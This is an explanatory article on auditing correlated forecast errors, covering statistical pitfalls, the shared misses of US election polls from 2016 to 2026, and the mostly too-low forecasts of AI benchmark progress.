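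Making forecasts consistent has had mixed effects on their accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other rules reliably improved. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) moved an AI system's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts perfectly consistent when asked to reconcile them, but 4% less accurate. A model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, or by 2.7% without that reasoning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses related checks to put a lower limit on the errors AI models share, without using the correct answers.

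### Groups chosen after the misses

An auditor who chooses the groups after seeing the results can find a pattern in any record with enough misses. For example, if 42 of 60 independent forecasts at 70% came true and the auditor sorts the hits first, six themes of 10 forecasts have 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 and 0 hits. The overdispersion total is then 52.4, well above the 37.1 that earlier looked like strong evidence of a common cause. A real grouping would be less crude, but an auditor who knows which forecasts failed can easily find a plausible label for several of them. The auditor might define "energy" to include a failed forecast about a shipping strike and exclude a correct one about a pipeline opening on time.

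A p-value is not valid for groups chosen by looking at the misses. There are about 5 × 10³⁹ ways to divide 60 questions into six groups of ten, so even a p-value of 2 in a million is not evidence of a common cause if the auditor was free to choose among them. This problem doesn't arise if someone fixed the groups before the outcomes were known, ideally when the forecaster wrote down the probabilities. Listing the assumptions behind each forecast is more useful than naming its subject, because a false assumption about a war can affect forecasts about energy, migration and elections together.

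An auditor who has only an old record can ask someone who doesn't know the outcomes to group the questions, or search for patterns in one half of the questions and test them on the other half. Suppose the first half suggests that migration forecasts are too high, and the second half contains ten migration questions, each forecast at 70%. If those forecasts were calibrated and independent, there would be only a 1% chance that three or fewer of the events would happen. But the same shock can affect both halves, so held-out questions from the same year can confirm that the grouped forecasts missed together but can't show that the problem will last.

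Auditors who try several groupings also need to correct for the number of tests. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty would need a p-value below 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Fortuna and Bertalanič applied Holm's method to six planned comparisons of instructions for AI models. Instructions that differed between team members seemed to reduce errors, but the effect was no longer significant after the correction. The six-theme result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 25,000 groupings, provided the auditor had honestly counted all the groupings tried.

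Registering predictions in advance makes such counts easier to trust. Beaumaster and Schrater list 73 preregistered predictions from the tests in their paper, of which 48 came true, 3 partly came true and 21 failed. They describe their analysis of human data, which includes the forecasting teams, as exploratory, so the finding about teammates still needs to be tested on new data.

Fixed groups don't help if the auditor chooses which ones to examine based on the outcomes. An audit prompted by a financial crisis that covers only that year's economic forecasts will favour forecasters who always predict a crisis. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) discuss this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. Scoring forecasters only when an extreme event happened rewards them for exaggerating its probability. Allen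 et al. recommend scores that give more weight to extreme values but still count the occasions when no extreme event happened.

Dividing a record too finely causes the opposite problem. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) simulated a test that sorts events by two people's forecasts, using five ranges for each person, and checks the first person's calibration in all 25 combinations. The first person always knew which range contained the true probability, so they should have passed. With 10,000 observations, they passed only 11% of the time, because some combinations were too rare to give reliable frequencies. Even with a million observations, they passed only 85% of the time.

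### Possible causes of a detected link

These tests detect dependence or miscalibration, but they don't identify the cause. The nine misses on migration could come from a war to which the forecaster had given a reasonable probability, from a false premise that borders would reopen, or from a statistics office changing its definition of a migrant, which would make the recorded outcomes wrong. All three would produce the same row in the table, the same chi-square total and the same estimate of r.

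Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 15 AI models made similar errors on the same estimation questions. They write that the correlations "do not identify the cause", which could be knowledge from similar training texts, something about the questions, or errors in the answer key. They flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Errors in the key were therefore not the main cause, which leaves the training texts and the questions.

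## Election polls that missed in the same direction

US elections provide many examples of correlated misses. Dozens of races end on the same night, many firms poll each one, and the official count shows the size and direction of every error. Polls understated support for Donald Trump and the Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024, then understated support for the Democrats in the 2026 midterms.

Pollsters usually measure the error in a candidate's lead. Here, the signed error is the Democrat's lead in the poll minus the Democrat's lead in the vote count, in percentage points, so a positive error means the poll was too favourable to the Democrat.

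### What averaging removes

If 1,000 respondents are a random sample, their answers give a candidate's share with a standard error of about 1.6 points, hence the familiar margin of error of plus or minus 3. Chance errors differ from poll to poll, so averaging 20 such polls reduces the standard error to 1.6/√20, or 0.35 points. But

error of the average = shared error + average of the separate errors,

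and only the last term shrinks. If all 20 polls put the Democrats' share 2 points too low because they reach too few young Democrats, the average will be 2 points too low as well, with an apparent margin of error of only 0.7. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, warn that when models blend many surveys, "shared biases can still skew results and inflate confidence".

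*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2018) measured the error that polls of the same race share by comparing 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied, so a stated margin of plus or minus 3 points is really about 7. On average, about 2 points of error were common to all the polls of a race. In a two-party race, an error of 2 points in one candidate's share is an error of 4 in the lead, because the other candidate's share is off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

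### Two forecasts of the 2016 election

Polling errors can also be shared between states. On the eve of the 2016 election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning, and Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99%. Both used mostly the same state polls. FiveThirtyEight assumed that if the polls were wrong in one state, they would probably be wrong in the same direction in similar states. Wang's model allowed for only a small shared error. Clinton led the polling averages in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but Trump won each state by less than a percentage point.

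A simplified election shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points in three states and needs to win only one of them. The error in each state's polling average follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, so she has a 15.9% chance of losing any given state. Her chance of losing all three depends on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation between state errors | Chance of losing all three | Chance of winning the election |
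|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.75 | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The polls and their accuracy are the same in every row, but defeat is about 40 times as likely in the last row as in the first.

Wang wrote after the election that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five. That mistake is enough to produce most of the gap between the two forecasts. A candidate who leads by 2 points has a 99.8% chance of winning if the correlated error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but a 72% chance if the standard deviation is 3.5 points.

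In earlier elections, polls had commonly shared errors of several points in the lead. This history is a better argument against giving Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016 than Trump's victory, which alone doesn't prove that 71% was right.

### Reviews of 2016, 2020 and 2024

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reviewed all three presidential elections and found at least two substantial causes of the 2016 miss. The first was late decisions, which were largely beyond the pollsters' control. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by about 30 points in Wisconsin and 17 in the other two. If the polls had split those Wisconsin voters evenly, their votes alone would have moved the lead by about 4 points. Many state pollsters also made a mistake in method. Their samples had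 too many college graduates, who tended to support Clinton, and they did not correct for it.

By 2020 most pollsters were adjusting for education, but the polls did worse than in 2016. Reviewers ruled out late deciders, a failure to adjust for education, and Trump supporters hiding their choice from interviewers as explanations. They suspected that Trump's supporters had been less willing to take part than other people of the same age, education and region, but couldn't confirm this because pollsters know little about the opinions of people who won't talk to them.

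In the 2024 review, Pasek and colleagues found an average absolute error of 3.3 points across 611 comparisons from the last two weeks of the campaign, down from 5.3 in 2020. The polls still missed in the same direction as before. The 60 national presidential polls had an average absolute error of 2.6 points and an average signed error of +2.5, so almost all of the error was on one side.

The 2024 polls also agreed closely with one another in the swing states. The reviewers found no evidence for some observers' suspicion that firms had adjusted their results to match their competitors'. They thought it more likely that firms had come to use similar political information when choosing and weighting their samples. Weighting counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Polls that use the same weights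 will tend to agree whether or not they are right.

Pasek and colleagues traced the remaining error to several groups. In Republican areas, the polls had too few Republicans relative to Democrats. They also overstated Hispanic support for the Democrats and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote this time. Most pollsters assumed that turnout would follow much the same pattern as in 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden. This explained a moderate share of the error.

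### Eighteen Senate races out of 22

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by more than the polls had indicated. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) compares the averages of polls from the final three weeks with the results. Across Senate, House and governor races and the national House vote, Democrats beat the averages by 3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, was about 2.8 points. Morris is a journalist who also runs his own polls, and he served on the 2024 review.

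Other analysts called the miss larger, mostly because they looked only at the national House vote. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, put the national gap at about 4 points the day after the election, and it grew to about 5 as counting continued. Morris's average over individual races shows a smaller miss in 2026 than in 2020, 1998 or 2016.

In the Senate, Democrats did better than their polling average in 18 of 22 races. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to favour either party, the chance of 18 or more on the Democratic side would be

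(7,315 + 1,540 + 231 + 22 + 1) / 2²² = 9,109 / 4,194,304 = 0.0022.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to choose 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 races out of 22. Eighteen misses in the Republicans' direction would have been just as surprising, so the auditor doubles the result to get the sign test's p-value of about 0.004. The test ignores the size of the errors, so Georgia, where the polls were off by almost 10 points, counts the same as a race where they were off by half a point.

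Such a low p-value is strong evidence that the errors were not independent and balanced. But it can't establish that polls are generally biased against Democrats, because a single mistake about the 2026 electorate may have affected all 22 races. To look for a lasting bias, the auditor has to compare elections:

| Year | Average signed error |
|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 |
| 2018 | +0.1 |
| 2020 | +4.6 |
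| 2022 | −0.6 |
| 2024 | +2.7 |
| 2026 | −3.5 |

The first five figures come from Pasek and colleagues and the last from Morris, who used a somewhat different method. The six figures average +1.1, with a standard error of 1.2, so they show no clear bias towards either party. Polls could still be biased only when Trump is on the ballot, since he was not on it in 2026. Three presidential misses in a row are weak evidence of such a bias, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

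Past errors are also a poor guide to the next one. In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini pointed out that summer polls of Senate races had overestimated Democrats by about 6 points over four election cycles. *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?* (Morris, 2026) extended the comparison back to 1998. The average error in the previous four cycles had the same direction as the next error in ten of fourteen cycles. In 2014, though, correcting for that average would have added 2 points to the Democrats' lead in polls that already overestimated it by 7.

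For each extra point of error in the previous four cycles, the next error was 0.57 points larger on average, with a standard error of 0.38. Morris concludes that past errors are almost useless for predicting the next one. That is right as practical advice, but fourteen cycles are too few to rule out a real connection. The range within two standard errors of 0.57 includes both 0, which would mean no connection, and 1, which would mean that past bias carries over in full.

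### Non-response or turnout

*How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) offers two main explanations for the 2026 miss. One is non-response bias, in which Democrats, or people about to switch to them, were less likely to answer than others in the same demographic and political groups. The other is that pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote.

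Only about half of eligible voters were expected to vote, so pollsters had to estimate which ones would. They can ask people whether they intend to vote, or predict it from personal characteristics and past turnout. They can then drop the unlikely voters or give each respondent a probability of voting, a method described in Trussler's *Election Polling*. According to an October NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Why Identifying Likely Voters Is So Hard* (2026), asking people whether they would vote and predicting it from their data pushed the results in opposite directions that year.

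The reason was a change in which party's supporters were most eager to vote. Morris (2026) reported in July, in *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms*, that likely voters had usually leaned more Republican than registered voters, but that the people most determined to vote in 2026 leaned more Democratic. A model based on earlier turnout would miss this change.

If non-response was the main problem, the samples should have had too few Democrats, or too few Trump voters who were changing sides. If turnout models caused the error, the full samples should have looked right, and the error should have appeared when pollsters selected the likely voters.

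Morris looked at the respondents in his own polls who said they would definitely vote. They had favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, a survey of people who actually voted in 2026, found a Harris lead of about 5 points. The definite voters in his September and October polls favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The two surveys also agreed on how many people were changing sides:

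| Vote in 2024 | Definite voters, October (Democrat / Republican) | Actual voters (Democrat / Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9% / 89% | 7% / 91% |
| Harris | 97% / 2% | 97% / 2% |
| Did not vote | 70% / 22% | 71% / 25% |

All of this points to turnout models. Morris also found that the models that relied most on people's voting records seemed to be the most wrong. In 2024, however, among the firms that answered the reviewers' questionnaire, those that used such records or modelled voters' characteristics had been more accurate than those that relied on what people said they would do.

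The test has limits, some of which Morris acknowledges. It checks for missing people mainly through respondents' recalled votes, so it could overlook other kinds of non-response. The Voter Poll is itself a survey, and people who refuse all surveys would be missing from both sides of the comparison. Morris also knew the result when he judged that the definite voters represented the electorate best. His samples may be better than other firms', so his findings can't rule out non-response bias across the industry.

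Independent evidence on who answered the polls gives little support to the non-response theory. Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys before the election, which would have made uncorrected polls too favourable to Democrats. This evidence doesn't rule out non-response within a smaller group, such as young or disaffected voters.

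A poll of Maine by Marist, described by Garcia (2026), in *The tortured pollsters department*, allows a direct check because it published results for both registered and likely voters:

| Race in Maine | Democratic lead, likely voters | Democratic lead, registered voters | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2 | 9 | about 6.4 |
| Governor | 0 | 11 | more than 17 |

The pollster would have come closer in both races without the turnout model. In the Senate race, the model turned an error of less than 3 points in one direction into an error of more than 4 in the other. In the governor's race, it accounts for 11 points of the miss, but the result among registered voters was still off by at least 6. Undecided voters and non-response may each explain some of that remaining error, so turnout probably doesn't explain the whole miss, even in this one poll.

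Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, argues instead that the polls failed to measure how far particular groups had moved. In polls that published figures by age, Democrats led by around 20 points among voters under 30, while a *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters found a lead of 41. He attributes about half of the national error to this gap, which is plausible: if under-30s cast one vote in eight, a 21-point error among them shifts the national lead by 2.6 points. He attributes the other half to the same problem among ethnic minorities. Polls had Democrats about 65 points ahead among black voters and 20 among Asian voters, compared with 80 and 30 in the later analysis.

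The pattern across states fits his account. In Kansas, Ohio, Maine and Iowa, which are mostly white, the polls missed by about as much as national polls. They missed by more in Texas and the Carolinas, which have large Hispanic or black populations. Georgia, where Morris found the biggest Senate miss, also has a large black population.

But the two halves overlap, because many young voters are also black, Hispanic or Asian, so Kellner can't add them together. A gap within an age group also doesn't show how it arose, because a turnout model that removes young people who have seldom voted will make the remaining young voters look less Democratic if the infrequent voters are the ones moving left. Pollsters could settle this by publishing the under-30 figures for everyone they interviewed, before applying any turnout model. A lead near 41 points would support Morris, and one near 20 would support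 Kellner. AtlasIntel, which recruits respondents at random online instead of using a standing panel, got figures for young voters close to the later analysis, and this one result already favours Kellner.

A late swing to the Democrats is a third possible explanation. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) cites the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos, who mentions late developments as a general reason for polls and results to differ. A late swing is unlikely to explain most of this miss, because it should have affected firms that polled at about the same time by similar amounts. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five firms in six close Senate races. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, although the firms did not all poll the same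 races. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats, so the firms erred in the same direction, but their methods seem to have greatly affected the size of their errors.

If the turnout diagnosis is right, the polls missed mainly because pollsters wrongly assumed that past voters would turn out in the usual proportions. Some evidence against this assumption was public by July, but pollsters had a reason to distrust that evidence, since respondents' own statements had been the less accurate guide two years earlier.

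### Corrections for earlier misses

Pollsters went into 2026 worried about missing Trump voters again. Rothschild cites an estimate that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 were weighted on party or past vote, and asks whether such corrections contributed to the new error. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives the repeated underestimation of Trump as one reason the center began weighting on past vote in June 2025.

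Some analysts saw the danger before the election. Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026) quotes the analyst Sean Trende, who suggested in October that pollsters might have overcorrected or be relying too heavily on 2024 turnout patterns. He also saw reasons for an error in the other direction. Some pollsters interviewed for Crilly's *Why angry ex-Trumpers could be skewing midterm polls* (2026) shared that second concern, fearing that their samples contained too many disenchanted Trump voters.

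One way weighting on past vote could cause an error is if a pollster makes the likely voters match the 2024 result, as though the same electorate would return. Garcia describes a YouGov poll of likely voters in Texas that seems to have had this problem. It gave the Democratic Senate candidate a lead of 6 points, and he won by 13. Its sample had voted for Trump over Harris by 52% to 40%, close to the state's 2024 result. Many Trump voters stay at home in a midterm, so an accurate sample should have been less favourable to Trump than that result.

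The other way involves people who no longer admit that they voted for Trump. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting argue in *Total Recall Bias* that unhappy Trump voters often say they didn't vote or chose a third party. Suppose 50 of 100 past voters chose Trump and 50 chose Harris. Two of the Trump voters now plan to vote Democratic and say they didn't vote in 2024. Of the other 48, 46 will vote Republican and 2 Democratic, and all the Harris voters will vote Democratic. The true Democratic lead is 54 − 46 = 8 points. The pollster finds only 48 people who say they voted for Trump, instead of the expected 50, and so weights each of them by 50/48. The two who hid their vote stay in the sample as non-voters, and the Democratic lead falls to about 6 points, so the weighting adds a 2-point error to a sample that was accurate.

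Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated before the election that this effect would make typical polls 1 to 2 points too low for Democrats, which is a substantial part of the miss but less than half. They also noted that a large shortage of Republicans among respondents could cancel out the effect. Their research group had a stake in the question because it normally weights on party registration or identification instead, and Morris sat on its polling committee.

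Morris told Paul Krugman in an interview (*After the Dem Sweep*) that in the 2025 elections for governor, pollsters who adjusted their samples to match the 2024 electorate had already underestimated Democrats more than other pollsters did. Nuttycombe and colleagues report that the average sample in Virginia matched the state's 2024 presidential result, but an exit poll found that the people who voted in 2025 had favoured Harris by 11.7 points.

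Some forms of the correction do no harm. Morris weighted all adults in his 2026 polls to the 2024 result and still found the right past vote among those who said they would definitely vote. He and Nir therefore defend weighting on past vote and blame how pollsters chose likely voters. Democrats were more willing to answer surveys, so dropping political weights altogether might have produced an error in the opposite direction. To measure how much the corrections contributed, firms would have to recalculate their 2026 polls with and without the political weights, using the same interviews and turnout model.

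## Forecasts of AI progress

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI systems' test scores have been too low. The misses cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and one mistaken belief about the speed of progress could have produced them all. But some forecasts from the same years were accurate or too high, which is hard to explain with a single cause.

### The low forecasts

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, which are evaluations that developers use to compare systems. The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022:

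| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the errors were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four such intervals about 5% of the time. Progress on the altered images, which test robustness, was slower than forecast.

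The forecast of 12.7% for MATH was too low because of a single release. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. The forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier.

The largest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of them were about AI, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

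| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad the superforecasters' miss looks depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 0.003% chance of all four happening. If one factor drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That is more than 700 times higher, but the forecasts would still be a clear miss.

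More recent forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. As a member of a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Both of his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

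### One growth rate, four misses

Todd attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise.

The research group Epoch AI has measured the change in trend with an index that combines many benchmarks. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024, and since then the best models have gained 14 points a year. The best models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. A forecaster who averaged the two rates would have expected 10 points a year.

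A logistic curve shows how that one number affects several forecasts. Let a be the best model's general ability, d a benchmark's difficulty and k the steepness with which scores rise as ability grows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))).

Rearranging gives

ln[score / (1 − score)] = k(a − d).

The left side is the log-odds of the score. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. The score itself rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%.

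Suppose that k is the same for four benchmarks, and that 10 points on the index add 1 to the log-odds. The old trend then adds 0.6 a year, the new one 1.4, and the halfway forecast 1.0. After two years the scores are:

| Starting score | Old trend | Halfway forecast | New trend (actual) | Signed error of the halfway forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | 13.1% | 25.1% | −12.0 |
| 10% | 26.9% | 45.1% | 64.6% | −19.5 |
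| 40% | 68.9% | 83.1% | 91.6% | −8.5 |
| 90% | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.3% | −0.8 |

One wrong growth rate has produced four errors in the same direction. The error is largest on the second benchmark only because its score was passing through the steep part of the curve. An auditor might mistake the large differences in size for evidence of separate causes, such as a special difficulty with that benchmark.

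The same curve explains Todd's second mistake. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while the third is only 0.20. Someone who sees a benchmark score rise two points in a year and adds two points for the next year will forecast far too little progress, and will make the same error on every benchmark that starts from a low score.

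The halfway trend understates growth by a factor of 1.4, which is too little to explain Todd's FrontierMath forecast on its own. OpenAI had reported a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, so Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 implied a rise of 0.40 in log-odds. By the end of 2025 the best score was already 40.7%, a rise of 0.78, nearly twice what he had expected. The misread scale, or something else, must also have contributed.

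In another miss, Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did, and he also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The second belief could have made his estimate too low even if he had known the right growth rate.

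Todd judges that his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected his two main mistakes at the end of 2025. This supports his diagnosis, but any later forecasts he could score by October 2026 covered less than a year, and the same fast trend affected all of them, so they are not independent tests of the diagnosis.

### A shock that became a false premise

Whether the 2024 speed-up was a shock or exposed a false premise depends on when someone made the forecast. Tournament participants in 2022 couldn't have known that reasoning models would arrive two years later, though they could have allowed for a breakthrough. By early 2025 the new trend was about six months old, and it was still reasonable to give some weight to the old one. A forecaster who in late 2026 still expected a return to the old trend would be relying on a false premise.

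The speed-up can't explain the misses of June 2022, which happened more than two years before it. Those forecasters may have made a similar mistake about an earlier change, but that would be a separate cause.

Steinhardt's second round also suggests that forecasters were making more than one mistake. In 2022, Hypermind's forecasters had underestimated progress on both language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. A year later the MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. If a single belief about the speed of progress had caused both earlier misses, correcting it should have improved both forecasts. Steinhardt's own forecasts, registered in July 2022, did well on both benchmarks, with the results at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

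### A survey with errors in both directions

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Their forecasts allow a direct test for a single wrong growth rate. On a logistic curve, each benchmark's log-odds rise by k times the growth in ability. Dividing the actual rise by the forecast rise cancels k, so a forecaster whose only mistake was the growth rate would get the same ratio on every benchmark. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the ratios are:

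| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Actual rise / forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

The ratios range from 0.5 to 1.9, and their geometric mean is about 1.1. The median forecasts were therefore nearly right about the overall pace but erred in both directions on particular benchmarks. Some people answered before o3's scores were public, when the starting points were 2% for FrontierMath and 55% for SWE-bench Verified. Using those starting points changes the last two ratios only to 1.0 and 0.7.

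Some of the participants' reasons applied to only one benchmark. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at finding security flaws might attract scrutiny. Some expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies were training their models to do well on it.

The near-perfect overall forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined two opposite errors. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result before o3's release and about 10 points above it afterward. The early forecasters all lacked the news about o3, and many of the later ones seem to have given it too much weight.

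FrontierMath itself was also faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the main set of 300. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had scored about 40% on the old version, scored 67% on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. The old score is consistent with the errors, since a model that solved 67% of the sound problems and got no credit for the 128 faulty ones would have scored 38%.

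Todd's comparison of 32% with 94% therefore mixes two versions of the test. About half of the rise from 40% to 94% came from the corrections. His forecast was still too low, because models had passed 32% on the old version by the end of 2025. For the survey, the faults lowered both the starting and final scores, so the ratio stays close to 1.0 if both are adjusted.

The forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's analysis thought in May 2025 that 75% was a reasonable forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year. When the result was 40.7%, he concluded that he had relied too much on the problems' difficulty ratings and on o3's sudden jump. He may have been right about both, but the corrected score is 67%, so errors in the test probably caused much of the apparent miss.

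### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

The scenario was too fast while most other forecasts were too slow, so a mistake shared by all forecasters can't explain the record. Each forecaster could still have used a single wrong growth rate, too high for the scenario and too low for the superforecasters. If that were the scenario's only mistake, though, actual progress should have lagged behind all its predictions. SWE-bench Verified scores did lag, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by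 the end of the year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them into categories, which gave aggregates from 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the grouped figures a better indicator. Grouping also stops a category with many related predictions from dominating the result. A competition organiser might give equal weight to each block of linked events for the same reason.

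An older tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, also had errors in both directions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly and found no overall bias in the forecasts. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The overall result hid these errors, as it did for the six themes whose hits and misses cancelled out. Prieto speculated about the causes of the ten largest misses and saw no "obvious common cause" behind the biggest surprises.

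Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

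### Economic effects

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This is evidence against the idea that people underestimate everything about AI. But it is only weak evidence against the idea that forecasters assumed the wrong growth rate for AI's abilities, because someone who wrongly expected slow progress would also have expected small economic effects.

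Revenue forecasts did much worse than benchmark forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of participants' 80% intervals contained the right figure, compared with an average of 81% for the survey's five benchmarks. Many participants had extrapolated twofold or threefold annual growth, but Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew 4.8-fold. Todd reports that superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

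The survey's median forecasts of benchmark scores were about right on average, while its revenue forecast was only half the actual figure. At least in that year, the participants' mistake about revenue seems to have been separate from any mistake about benchmarks. More generally, revenue misses and low benchmark forecasts could have the same cause if better models attract more customers.

### How many independent observations there are

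The forecasting records overlap heavily. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU. FrontierMath appears in both Todd's forecasts and the AI Digest survey, and SWE-bench Verified appears in both the survey and *AI 2027*. One new model can also set record scores on several benchmarks at once, just as one recession can ruin many companies.

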